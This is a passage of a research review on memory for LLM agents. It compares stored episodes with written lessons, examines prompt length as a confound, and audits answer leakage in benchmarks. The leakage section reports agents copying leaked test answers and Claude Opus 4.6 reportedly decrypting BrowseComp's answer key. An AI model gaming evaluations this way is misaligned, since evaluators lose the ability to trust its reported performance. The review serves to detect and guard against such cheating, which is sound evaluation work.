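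The researchers used ALFWorld to compare stored episodes with three systems that write lessons. One of these, Dynamic Cheatsheet, keeps a single summary and rewrites it as the agent works. The table gives the percentage of chores solved, averaged over four repeats.

| Model | No memory | Episodes | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.6 | 91.1 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 57.1 |
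| GPT-5-mini | 50.5 | 81.9 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 48.2 |

The harness had summarized each of these episodes separately, but it never merged or revised them afterward. In AppWorld, however, lessons worked better than episodes. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 74% of tasks with ACE's lessons, compared with at most 70% with any selection of episodes and 68% with no memory.

### Which part of the rewriting does the damage

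Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons. The table shows its accuracy on ARC-AGI Stream after 400 updates.

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
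| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The influence of old lessons on new ones may do at least as much damage as rewriting, which the researchers call the most damaging step. Forbidding rewrites added about 7 points, and hiding the old lessons added another 20. With only 50 test puzzles and no repeats for the three middle rows, the 7 points could be chance. Hiding old lessons stopped helping when the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles instead of after each one.

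Distilling an episode once seems to do much less harm. The model scored 70.4% when the stored solutions were in ordinary language instead of code, almost the same as with lessons it had written without seeing earlier ones. Less frequent updates also helped. With one update for every 32 puzzles, the version that could rewrite its lessons ended at 59.0%, slightly higher than it started. These results favor occasional revision, such as Anthropic's offline revision of agents' notes, over revision after every task.

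On a web page about the study, Zhang explains the decline as a loop in which the model treats its own previous output as fact. Each new version tends to lose the least predictable details of the last one, such as a particular color or a limit, and the text drifts toward what the model predicts a good lesson looks like.

### Agents that choose what to keep

In another version of the stream, the agent stores full episodes and lessons separately. Some agents can choose to keep an episode, delete an entry or combine episodes into a lesson. Others have to write lessons at every step and can't carry episodes over to the next.

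The agents that could choose what to store quickly filled their episode store, which held 50 or 100 entries, and wrote few lessons. Over 400 puzzles that they had to solve themselves, they did at least as well as the agents forced to write lessons, with both models tested. An agent with both stores kept nearly all of its gain from memory when it could read only its episodes, but did no better than without memory when it could read only its lessons. Agents that could only keep or delete episodes did as well as those with a full choice.

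The benefit of the choice itself is uncertain. The paper's abstract reports that having the choice doubled accuracy, but the averages over ten runs don't show a doubling. When agents updated after every puzzle, those with a choice scored 49.0% and those without scored 43.2%. When they updated after every 8 or 32 puzzles, the agents with a choice scored 8.0 and 3.6 points lower, respectively, than those without.

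Performance also declined when an agent could manage its own memory. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control over its notes and tested it with four models. All four improved at first, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 10 points below their scores without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then finished at 48%.

The puzzle results are mostly evidence that stored episodes help on familiar tasks. Six selection rules and seven operations allow only 42 combinations, so a store of 400 solved puzzles probably contains a close match for most of the test puzzles. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping episodes as evidence for now and writing lessons selectively. They don't recommend keeping every episode forever. They expect that agents will eventually need abstraction to transfer what they have learned, because raw histories grow without limit and are hard to recombine.

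### The evidence for lessons

*ArcMemo* tests lessons on ARC puzzles that the agent's memory doesn't cover. Ho and colleagues first had a model break down human-written Python solutions to 160 puzzles into concepts. Each concept has a description, cues for when it applies, and defined inputs and outputs, like a function in a program. An input can be a procedure, so the concept "sort objects" can take the sorting rule. For each new puzzle, a reasoning model explores which concepts might fit and how they could combine.

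The researchers tested OpenAI's o4-mini on 100 other puzzles. It scored 55.2% without memory, 57.7% with a fixed cheat sheet included in every prompt, and 59.3% with selected concepts. The gain of about 4 points from concepts is modest for three runs, since the score without memory had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. When the model could retry twice after seeing its program fail, it scored 69.0% without memory, 71.3% with the cheat sheet, and 70.8% with concepts, which reduced the gain from concepts to less than 2 points.

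Choosing the right concepts was essential. Putting all of them in the prompt gave a score of 55.2%, no better than without memory. An early version, which used a different model and searched for concepts by similarity, lowered the score from 26% to 22%. The search matched wording, and most of the concepts it found were irrelevant.

Ho and colleagues didn't test the original solutions as memory, so their results can't show whether concepts work better than full episodes. A small check with ten puzzles suggests that adding detail involves a trade-off. Four puzzles were solved with the most detailed version of some handwritten concepts, and generally fewer with shorter versions. But the more precisely a concept described its original situation, the harder it was to match to a new one. In *Continual-ARC*, even the right building blocks didn't help GLM with unfamiliar puzzles.

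*PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares lessons with raw records. Its system breaks each episode into steps, then extracts facts and procedures from them. For example, a procedure for finding the cheapest product is to search for the item and sort the results by price. It leaves out the original web pages, which can contain thousands of irrelevant words. The system links the facts and procedures in a graph, retrieves the relevant ones and condenses them for the current task.

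The researchers tested the same system on questions about long conversations, questions that combine facts from Wikipedia, and tasks on simulated websites. They report that it beat retrieval of raw text on all three, and that the condensing step cut the memory text in the prompt by a factor of 10 to 100. On the first two benchmarks, the answer is already in the stored material, so they test how well the system finds information. The web tasks come closer to testing whether it can solve a new kind of problem.

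PlugMem also keeps the episodes and links each extracted fact to the steps it came from, so the agent can trace the fact back to the evidence. It is therefore a good argument for not putting full episodes into the prompt, but it gives little reason to discard them.

### What to discard

Any store that keeps growing will eventually need a rule for discarding records. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) compared several rules in ALFWorld using GPT-5-mini. The agent stored records of 100 chores, then attempted 50 held-out chores of the same general types with its memory frozen. It solved 39 without memory, 47 with all 100 records, and 48 or 49 with stores limited to 50 records. Deleting the oldest record was enough to reach 48.

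To make the choice matter, Reddy added three fake failed attempts after each real one, so that 75% of the store was noise. The fakes had the same task descriptions as the real records, so a similarity search retrieved them too. A record counted as relevant if it was a success on a closely matching task. The share of retrieved records that were relevant fell from 20.2% to 12.4% with an unlimited store, and from 15.8% to 3.8% when the oldest records were deleted. A rule that also considered success, repetition and past usefulness kept the share at about 17%. But success rates barely differed, at 95% with the unlimited store, 94% with deletion of the oldest and 97% with the third rule, compared with 88% for no memory.

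An accurate record can also become harmful when the world changes. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks in which the correct tool changed without warning. After the change, an agent that kept every record active succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. The simulation used fixed rules instead of a language model, so it can't show how often a real agent would follow an outdated record.

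Replacing old records with newer ones didn't help in this simulation. The agent saved a new record only after a success, and the old record kept it from succeeding. TEPA instead counts how often later results support or contradict a record. With s results in support and f against, it estimates the chance that the record is still valid as:

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

A record with three results in its favor and nine against scores 4/14, or about 0.29, which is below the threshold of 0.30, so the harness stops retrieving it. A second rule uses only recent results and can exclude a record sooner. With these rules, the agent succeeded 95.0% of the time after the change. The harness moves rejected records to an archive so it can use them again if the old conditions return.

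The researchers also had a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answer questions about facts that later statements had replaced. It answered 58.3% correctly when all statements stayed active and 89.0% with TEPA, the same as when each new value replaced the old one. On a much longer version of the test, however, TEPA scored zero, while keeping all statements active scored 35.0%. A rule that protects an agent from outdated facts can therefore still leave it unable to find the current ones.

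*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested how outdated records affect tool-using LLM agents. When the researchers replaced some records with outdated ones in one set of tasks, the harm was statistically clear for only one of the memory designs. Even when retrieval supplied the current value, the agent used it in only 30 of 55 harder tasks.

Both episodes and lessons can become outdated, but rewriting a memory in place destroys the earlier values. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that did this answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while two systems that kept the old values answered nearly all of them correctly. One response is to link each lesson to its source, as WikiTrace does in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), so that the agent can check whether the lesson applies to the current task.

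Such a link helps only if the agent follows it and the source is still current. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) notes that if the environment changes without producing a new record, nothing in the store will contradict the old one, so the agent has to check the environment itself. Each check takes time or costs money. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) found that models with a limited budget for checks often relied on outdated constraints even when links to the evidence were available. Rules for choosing which memories to check could make their decisions accurate again.

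## Prompt length as a rival explanation

A harness gives the model its stored episodes or lessons as extra text in the prompt, which the reset run lacks. If the agent with memory scores higher, the cause may be the content of that text, or it may be an effect that almost any extra text would have had.

### How extra text can raise a score

Any episode from an environment shows the agent commands that work there, even if it records a different chore. Knowing which commands work can help substantially. Some studies list the possible commands at each step, and when Ferraz and colleagues left out that list in early trials, scores fell by about 15%.

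The layout of the text also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B solved 29.9% of the chores in ALFWorld with no retrieved episodes. With four, it solved 83.6% when the harness presented the episodes as structured chat records, but only 1.5% when the harness presented the same episodes as plain text.

Extra text may also lead a model to reason longer or check its work, as may have happened with the unrelated notes in the energy-forecasting projects.

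### How it can lower a score

Du, Tian and colleagues tested whether longer prompts hurt performance even when a model can find everything it needs (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, 2025). They split short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming into the necessary information and the question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the information exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on them fell by about 24 points.

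The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank space, and then blocked the models from reading the filler. In that last test, the filler only increased the distance between the information and the question. Llama still lost 50 points on two of the four tasks and about 20 on the other two. Mistral-7B lost between 8 and 34. Putting the information right next to the question, after the blank space, didn't prevent the losses.

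Scores fell less for larger models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space in the prompt, GPT-4o lost 7 points on arithmetic word problems and 3 or fewer on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the word problems, so adding blank space can also raise a score.

All five models in that study are now old. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tests newer ones on 111 tasks from real software projects, with four attempts at each. In one condition, the prompt includes a short lesson from earlier work on the same project. The designers kept only tasks for which such a lesson had already helped another model. In a second condition, the prompt includes a fixed passage of everyday sentences unrelated to software.

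| Model | Solved, no memory | Solved, irrelevant passage | Solved, relevant lesson | Steps, no memory | Steps, irrelevant passage | Steps, relevant lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 67.1% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 50.3 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 54.3% | 57.4% | 77.1 | 69.3 | 66.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 69.1% | 74.3% | 56.0 | 55.9 | 53.8 |

The irrelevant passage lowered all three success rates slightly, though every change from the no-memory score could be due to chance. It reduced the number of steps in DeepSeek's attempts as much as the relevant lesson did, and with GLM-5 it produced most of the lesson's reduction. In studies where memory mainly makes agents faster, the speedup may therefore come from the longer prompt rather than from what the memory contains.

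The benchmark also tests four memory systems that choose their own records, some of which are long transcripts. In 62 cases where a long record had lowered the score, the researchers deleted the lines that looked like stray instructions. On average, this recovered 0.60 of the four attempts. Deleting the same number of other lines at random recovered 0.48, so most of the harm seems to come from the volume of text. Part of the recovery may be luck, because the researchers selected cases where the score had already dropped.

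Even one added record can change an answer for reasons unrelated to its content. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave a model stored records of web pages and asked it factual questions. Repeating a question under identical conditions never changed the score, but moving the added record elsewhere in the prompt changed the answer in 8 of 12 pilot cases. When they paired records with questions at random, the added record corrected 11.8% of the wrong answers and made 14.5% of the right ones wrong. Some of those records contained the answer, so these rates are upper limits on the effect of irrelevant text. Still, if an agent fails a handful of tasks without an episode and solves them with one, that is weak evidence that the episode's content helped.

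### Controls and what they rule out

The most direct control replaces the retrieved episodes with irrelevant ones of equal length. If these come from the same environment, they also show the agent the format and the available actions, so any remaining advantage of the relevant episodes must come from their relevance. *VibeMemBench* instead uses a passage of everyday sentences, which controls only for the presence of extra text, and doesn't match its length to that of the lessons.

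Giving prompts the same token limit also doesn't ensure that they are equally long. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), two controls had a limit of 2,048 tokens. The control that filled the limit by cutting off the last record partway averaged 2,004 tokens, while the one that mostly kept records whole averaged about 1,500.

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the same record on questions it helps to answer and on similar questions it doesn't. The gain was 33 percentage points larger on the first kind (95% interval 21 to 46). In a smaller test, a model picked out records that seemed to contain the needed information. Adding them raised accuracy from 15.6% to 50.0%, while records paired with other questions left it about the same, at 11.9% compared with 14.3%. The content clearly mattered here, but the task was to find a stored fact. On software repairs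 and scientific programming, even the full records had no measurable effect.

A third option is to keep the relevant episodes but scramble their outcome labels, so that some failures are marked "success" and some successes "failure". The prompt's length and nearly all its words stay the same. If the score doesn't change, the agent isn't learning from which attempts worked, although it may still be using other details, such as where objects are kept.

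Experimenters can also show the same few good examples on every task. This tests whether the agent needs to search a growing memory or only needs a demonstration of how to do such tasks. Ho and colleagues tested a control of this kind on grid puzzles, a fixed cheat sheet, and it produced more than half the gain that selected concepts did.

The remaining controls account for the tokens and money used to write and read memory records, which an agent without memory could use for longer reasoning or more attempts. In Ho and colleagues' study, two retries raised the score over three times as much as selected concepts did, although the researchers didn't match the costs. With extra attempts, the agent also needs a way to choose among its answers, such as a test it can run, or it may discard a correct one.

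### A comparison with four arms

Suppose an agent attempts the same tasks in four ways.

| Arm | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 50% |
| Irrelevant episodes of equal length | 54% |
| Relevant episodes | 60% |
| No memory, with extra attempts at the same cost as the relevant episodes | 59% |

A study with only the first and third arms would report that memory adds 10 points. The second arm shows that any episodes from the environment add 4 of those points, which leaves 6 attributable to the remembered content. The fourth arm shows that spending the same money on retries would add 9 points, so memory adds only 1 point more than retries.

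A scientist who wants to know whether the agent uses what it remembers should look at the 6, while someone deciding whether to build a memory should look at the 1, unless the agent gets only one attempt or can't check its answers.

Even 6 points could be too high an estimate of how much the content helped. If the irrelevant episodes distracted the agent, they lowered the baseline. Suppose they added 7 points by showing the format and took away 3 by distracting the agent. With relevant episodes that showed the format without distracting it, the agent would score 57% before their content helped at all, so the content would account for only 3 of the 6 points.

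Detecting differences this small also requires many tasks. If each arm used a separate sample, it would take about 540 tasks per arm for a gap between 54% and 60% to reach twice its standard error, and about 19,000 per arm for a gap between 59% and 60%. Using the same tasks in every arm usually reduces the number required, but many of the tests described so far have 50 to 150 tasks.

An arm with irrelevant text can also expose patterns that are due to chance. *VibeMemBench* compares how the same record affected DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code. In 118 cases, the record changed both models' results. One model improved and the other got worse in 64 of these, and in 61 of those 64, the model that improved had done worse without memory. The researchers conclude that a record's value depends on how much room the model has to improve. But a model that was unlucky in its four attempts without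 memory will tend to do better in the next four, whatever is in its prompt. Repeating the comparison with irrelevant text would show how much of the pattern is due to luck.

### The controls in the small worlds

Lampinen and colleagues allowed four to eight times as much text per example in the models they trained with retrieval as in the weights-only models. In the reversal world, for instance, the limit was 128 tokens with retrieval and 32 without. They ran three controls to check whether this difference explained their results.

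In the first control, the researchers trained weights-only models on larger batches. A batch is the set of examples a network learns from in one update. Retrieved documents might act like extra examples, even though the researchers didn't train the model to predict them, so they enlarged the batches by an equivalent amount. The weights-only models learned from more text than the retrieval models did, but they still showed no notable generalization in the codebook or reversal worlds.

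In the second control, the model received irrelevant documents in both training and testing, to test whether varied surrounding text makes a model store facts more robustly. The researchers ran this control only in the reversal world, where the model failed on the held-out reversals and did slightly worse on facts in their original order.

The third control used the maze in which agents imitate optimal routes. The researchers trained agents with base sequence lengths of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, then gave the weights-only agents longer sequences or larger batches. These changes helped noticeably only at the shortest length, while retrieval helped much more. They report no matching controls for the natural-text world, where the gain from retrieval was modest, or for the maze that agents learned by trial and error.

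These results make prompt length an unlikely explanation for the gains in the worlds tested. They don't rule it out for LLM agents, because the small models had already practiced the format of their task on thousands of examples and could learn little more from an irrelevant document. An LLM agent in an unfamiliar environment can learn how to act there from any episode, even an irrelevant one.

### More episodes, longer prompts

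Ferraz and colleagues varied how many episodes the harness retrieved. The table shows results for Ministral 3-8B with its original weights. The prompt lengths and step counts are for ALFWorld.

| Episodes retrieved | Prompt tokens per step | Steps per chore | Solved, ALFWorld | Solved, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 48.0 | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| 1 | 1,852 | 34.4 | 39.3% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 3,097 | 29.8 | 51.0% | 34.7% |
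| 4 | 5,598 | 25.7 | 64.2% | 34.5% |
| 5 | 6,866 | 25.0 | 67.2% | 31.5% |

The first episode brought more than half of the total gain in both environments. In ScienceWorld, the benefit stopped growing after two episodes. In ALFWorld, the other three models tested with five episodes did slightly worse than with four. A version of Qwen 2.5-7B trained for very long inputs kept improving in ScienceWorld, from 11.4% with one episode to 24.8% with five, while the standard version stayed between 7% and 12%. This fits the idea that prompt length limits how many episodes a model can use, though the two versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

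The study did not test irrelevant text of the same length as the episodes. The closest comparison is the test of easy episodes on hard chores described earlier. With one, two and four episodes of hard chores, Ministral solved 33.9%, 47.0% and 62.8% of the hard chores in ALFWorld. With the same numbers of easy episodes, it solved 5.5%, 11.5% and 7.1%. The prompt grew in both cases, but the success rate kept rising only with episodes of hard chores, so extra text probably explains little of the gain on these chores.

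Extra attempts can't explain the gain either. The agent uses about 23,500 prompt tokens per chore without memory and 171,700 with five episodes (tokens per step times number of steps), so the agent without memory could make about seven attempts for the same number of tokens. That agent solves 4.5% of the chores in one attempt. If attempts were independent and someone could recognize a success, seven attempts would solve at most 1 − (1 − 0.045)⁷, or about 28%, compared with 67.2% for the agent with episodes. Retries would be a much stronger rival explanation for a model that already solves half of its tasks.

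The run with five episodes took only 32% more computing time than the run without memory, because the agent needed fewer steps and the model could reuse its earlier processing of unchanged text. A budget of equal computing time would therefore allow about one and a third attempts without memory, instead of seven.

### Controls in the other main studies

Qin and colleagues used unrelated notes as a control, the most informative one among the sequence tests. Memento has no matching run with random cases, and *Continual Learning Bench* measures gains against a reset run, so those gains include any effect of the longer prompt.

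The two tests in *Continual-ARC* provide a control for prompt length. When Lenton and colleagues put all of the teacher's notes in the student's prompt, the student saw the same long text on every puzzle but saved budget only on familiar ones. A general effect of longer prompts should appear on both tests, so it can't explain that saving. On the unfamiliar puzzles, though, harm from the long prompt could have hidden a small benefit from the notes.

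## Leakage as a rival explanation

An agent's score can also rise because it gets the answer to a test item without solving the item. Subtracting the score of a reset run removes this effect only if the leak helps both runs equally. Both runs can use an answer the model memorized in pretraining, but only the run with memory can use an answer in the memory store, so the whole increase from that answer is counted as a gain from memory.

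A leak that both runs can access equally at first can also come to favor the run with memory. Suppose an agent finds a web page of test answers during its third task and saves the address. It can return to that page on every later task, while the reset run has to find it again each time. The difference between the two runs then looks like learning, although the agent has only stored the location of the answers.

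### Test questions and near-copies in the store

The simplest leak is a store that already holds the test question. Memento began with an empty store and went through GAIA's validation questions three times, saving its attempts labeled right or wrong. From the second pass on, the store therefore held earlier attempts at the same questions. Zhou and colleagues report a score of 87.88%, which counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

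Memento's five passes through the seven question collections have the same problem. If a question counted as solved once any pass had solved it, that would also explain why the agent without memory improved over those passes.

Near-copies of stored episodes are harder to spot than exact ones. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests Hippocam, a memory system that condenses an agent's history into increasingly general notes but keeps the original messages. In one ALFWorld experiment, it solved every test chore. Each chore had its own game file, so a search for identical files would have found no overlap with the stored episodes. But some chores matched a stored episode in task and room, and differed only in where the objects were. Zeng and colleagues disclose this and describe the experiment as a test of reuse within one domain.

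### What the model already knew

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs from public Python projects, is a clear case of test material in pretraining data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. For another, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description never mentioned.

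GPT-5 was given the correct fix before it asked these questions, so the researchers used another model to check that its questions didn't reveal too much. The probing shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. *SWE-Bench-CL* takes its tasks from this set. The software issues in *No Reset* come from SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI found fewer and less complete leaks.

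A subtler problem is that stored episodes may help a model more reliably apply knowledge it already has. Suppose a model learned the answers to 70 of 100 test questions in pretraining. Without memory, it gets 60 of those right and misses the other 10 because it misreads the question or trusts a bad search result. It also works out 5 of the 30 answers it didn't learn. With stored episodes as examples of how to plan a search and phrase an answer, it gets 68 of the 70 right, but still only 5 of the other 30.

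Comparison with the reset run shows a gain of 8 points but not its source. If the gain came from leakage, it would be zero on questions about things the model had never read. The 8 points would still be useful to a user, but they aren't evidence that memory helps with problems outside the model's training.

Memento's experiments suggest this may have happened. The table shows the percentage of answers judged correct on the three collections that Zhou and colleagues call out-of-distribution. The figures come from their comparison of Memento's components on all seven collections, not from the transfer test.

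| Collection | Model alone, no tools | Model with tools | Full agent without memory | Full agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusiQue | 35.7 | 39.7 | 43.8 | 53.3 |
| Bamboogle | 84.0 | 77.6 | 83.2 | 92.8 |
| PopQA | 53.5 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 72.5 |

The evidence for contamination is that average scores across all seven collections fell when the model gained search and other tools. The word-overlap score dropped by 18.0 points, and the share of answers judged correct dropped by 2.1. This evidence is weak because longer answers would lower the word-overlap score, and poor search results could explain the small drop in correct answers.

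The Bamboogle results are more informative. Zhou and colleagues describe its questions as curated to minimize contamination, yet the model answered 84.0% of them with no tools at all. Search and planning together did no better, and adding memory then raised the score by 9.6 points. Whether the model had seen the questions or only knew the facts, most of the answers were within its training, and the stored cases may have kept the agent from missing answers the model already knew. This explanation is less convincing for MusiQue, where the model alone answered only 35.7% and memory still added 9.5 points.

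Even tests designed to require web research have this problem. According to the news site The Decoder, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without search tools on BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions. MiniMax M2.5 still solved 44.5% of them, and Kimi K2.6 solved 62% of a Chinese version.

### Answers found by searching the web

An agent with a search engine can find the test itself. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on public question sets and checked whether they retrieved copies of the tests from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the agents retrieved such copies for a little over 3% of the questions. In one transcript, the agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found.

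Questions with leaked answers might also be easier, so Han and colleagues repeated the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. So few questions were affected that this lowers the score on the whole test by at most about half a point. But copies on other sites remained available.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage more widely in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six sets of medical questions. They distinguish search results that point to a benchmark, pages that contain a question's wording or source, and pages that give both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent they studied most closely retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its tentative answers were correct 19% of the time just before it found a page with the answer and 79% just after.

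The effect on overall scores is less certain. Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at about 4 points, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They detected an explicit answer for only 3 of those questions, so copying probably accounts for no more than about 2 points.

They also tested commercial agents on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers could hardly raise its score. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Restricting an agent to reputable sources therefore doesn't prevent leakage if the test comes from those sources.

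These studies didn't test memory that persists across tasks. An agent with such memory could store a leaked answer, the address of a page with more leaked answers, or a search method that tends to find such pages.

### Reference answers revealed after each task

Some experiments give the agent the correct answer on purpose. Zeng and colleagues ran two task streams from StreamBench, one on diagnosing patients and the other on choosing the right software tool from 50. After each prediction, the agent learned whether it was correct and saw a reference answer, which it could store. Averaged over the first 150 tasks of each stream, the model scored 69.0% without memory and 81.7% with Hippocam.

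Saving revealed answers is legitimate learning if the experimenter scores each prediction before revealing the answer and the later tasks are different. Some real work provides such feedback, since a doctor, for example, may later learn a patient's confirmed diagnosis. Saving answers becomes leakage if the same task or a near-copy is scored later, or if the agent takes its saved answers into another test that contains the same tasks.

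Even legitimate feedback affects how a gain should be interpreted. The tool stream has only 50 possible answers, so over 300 tasks each tool would be correct six times on average. An agent can often match a new request to an old one with the same answer, so the new request is another instance of a familiar task. The run without memory also had no labeled examples from earlier tasks. Adding those examples to its prompt would show how much of the 12.7-point gain depends on how Hippocam organizes them. The examples didn't help every system, since ReasoningBank scored 68.3% with the same feedback.

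*Continual-ARC* gives the agent only feedback on whether its answer was right. Lenton and colleagues chose this because showing the correct grid after a failure would turn the stream of tasks into supervised learning. This restriction is less effective at preventing leakage on questions with two possible answers, because knowing whether one answer is right reveals the correct answer.

### Settings chosen on the test

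Experimenters can also leak information from a test by using it to choose an agent's settings. Suppose they test six settings on 125 questions, and each setting has a true success rate of 85%. Chance gives each score a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If the six scores vary independently, the best one will be about 4 points above the true rate on average.

Zhou and colleagues tested their agent with six different numbers of retrieved cases on all seven of their collections, and four cases gave the best average score. They then used four cases in the transfer test, even though the three collections in that test had been part of the comparison. Judging by the published scores, this seems to have inflated the transfer results very little. With four cases, the agent scored 0.2 points below its average across the six settings on MusiQue, 0.1 below it on Bamboogle and 0.6 above it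 on PopQA.

Another way to check for leakage is to remove the questions that influenced the choice. Lenton and colleagues did this for their weight training, and most of the gain remained.

### Agents that reach the evaluation itself

A capable agent may look for the answer key. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model recognized it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that cheating on agent benchmarks is already a problem for evaluators and could get worse as models improve.

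The developer of a memory system could also cheat by placing answers in its notes before the test. The research group DebugML found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark. It used Meerkat, a tool that groups similar transcripts and searches them for violations, including ones that no single transcript reveals.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark open to outside submissions, now requires a full transcript of every successful attempt. An attempt scores zero if the agent found the solution online, and the organizers remove submissions that cheated. For agents with memory, reviewers would also need to read the memory store, because an agent may reuse a shortcut from one task on many others, with no sign in the later transcripts of how it found the shortcut.

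### Guards and their limits

| Guard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh generated instances | Reusing a stored answer | The rule behind the instances may be public |
| Private rules or questions | Copies in pretraining data or online | Repeated testing can expose them, and outsiders can't check their quality |
| Invented schemas | Knowing an environment's layout in advance | Later models may train on the published schema |
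| Splits by date | Training on the test questions | Old knowledge may answer new questions, and the split expires as new models arrive |
| Disjoint hold-out sets | Storing the test items themselves | The sets may share sources or contain near-copies |
| Memory frozen at test | Carrying answers from one test item to the next | The store may already contain a leak |
| Overlap checks | Copies that resemble the test item | Paraphrases and translations may pass |

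Preventing leakage often takes several guards. The puzzles in *Continual-ARC* are public, so fresh grids prevent an agent from reusing an answer but not from recognizing a rule it saw in pretraining. The benchmark gives each puzzle a new label in every run so that an agent can't look it up by its public name. For outside submissions, Lenton and colleagues run the learner's code themselves on private rules, 25 in the stream and 25 in the held-out test.

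Asawa and colleagues disguised the database in *Continual Learning Bench* for a similar reason. If a later model trained on the published layout, its reset score would probably rise, so researchers should track that score as well as the gain.

Limiting a search by date is only as reliable as the dates recorded for the pages. Han and colleagues restricted Perplexity's searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores fell on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that later pages had helped. However, pages without a recorded date could get through the filter.

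Overlap checks also miss some leaks and raise some false alarms. Searching for the addresses of sites known to host test questions misses copies elsewhere, and a match doesn't prove that the agent benefited. In Wang and colleagues' tests, questions with a suspicious address in the search results had higher accuracy on four benchmarks and lower accuracy on two. Having a language model read the retrieved pages worked better. On one set, it found 83.3% of the leaked answers that human reviewers had identified and raised no false alarms.

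Freezing the memory works well against leaks between test items, but it doesn't replace a run with the memory reset. Zeng and colleagues filled Hippocam's memory with experience from household chores in ALFWorld, then tested it on science experiments in ScienceWorld. They restored the same stored memory before every experiment, so nothing learned on one could reach the next. Hippocam averaged 78.9% progress, compared with 48.8% for the plain model. But the plain model lacked Hippocam's harness as well as its memory, so the 30-point difference doesn't measure what the chores contributed.

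Another of their tests comes closer. Hippocam did the science experiments in sequence, either with its household memory or starting from nothing, and kept learning in both cases. It scored 75.1% with the household memory and 55.9% without. The household and science environments are similar in that both are text simulations in which the agent handles objects. Each result comes from a single run, and four of the other six memory systems did worse after the household chores. In a second pair of tasks, practice on Wikipedia questions added 6 points on checking factual claims, but only 2 when the researchers extracted the agent's answers differently.

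### Auditing a claimed gain

Someone who wants to check a reported gain on out-of-distribution tasks can work through these steps:

1. Name the reference set. Write down whether the test tasks lie outside the store, the fine-tuning data, the pretraining data or all three.
2. Search the store for the test items, near-copies and shared sources, and read the closest matches.
3. Give the model each test question several times without tools or memory. Report the gain separately for questions it can't answer.
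4. Search the transcripts for pages or files that contain answers. Block them and repeat both the run with memory and the reset run.
5. Find out what feedback the agent received and when it entered the store. Freeze the store during the test.
6. List the settings that anyone chose by looking at test scores, and repeat the test on items that played no part in the choice.
7. On the items that remain, compare relevant episodes with an empty store and with irrelevant episodes of equal length.

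Memento reports gains on questions from three collections, none of which supplied its stored cases. All the collections are public, though, so the questions may well be in the models' pretraining data.

Some MusiQue questions include parts taken from Natural Questions, which a search of the store for identical questions would miss. Checking for leakage also requires reading the stored cases, because they could contain facts the agent found during an attempt. Zhou and colleagues save only the last step of each attempt, but they note that the planner's state often includes information from earlier steps.

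Asking the questions without tools matters most for Bamboogle, because the model alone could answer most of its questions. Memory added 12 correct answers, but only results for individual questions would show whether the model could already answer most of those 12 alone. On MusiQue, the model alone failed nearly two thirds of the questions, which leaves much more room for memory to help with questions the model couldn't already answer.

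Live web search was available with and without memory, so leaked pages would produce a gain from memory only if the stored cases changed how the agent searched. The choice to retrieve four cases had little effect on the scores above. The researchers report no run with irrelevant cases.

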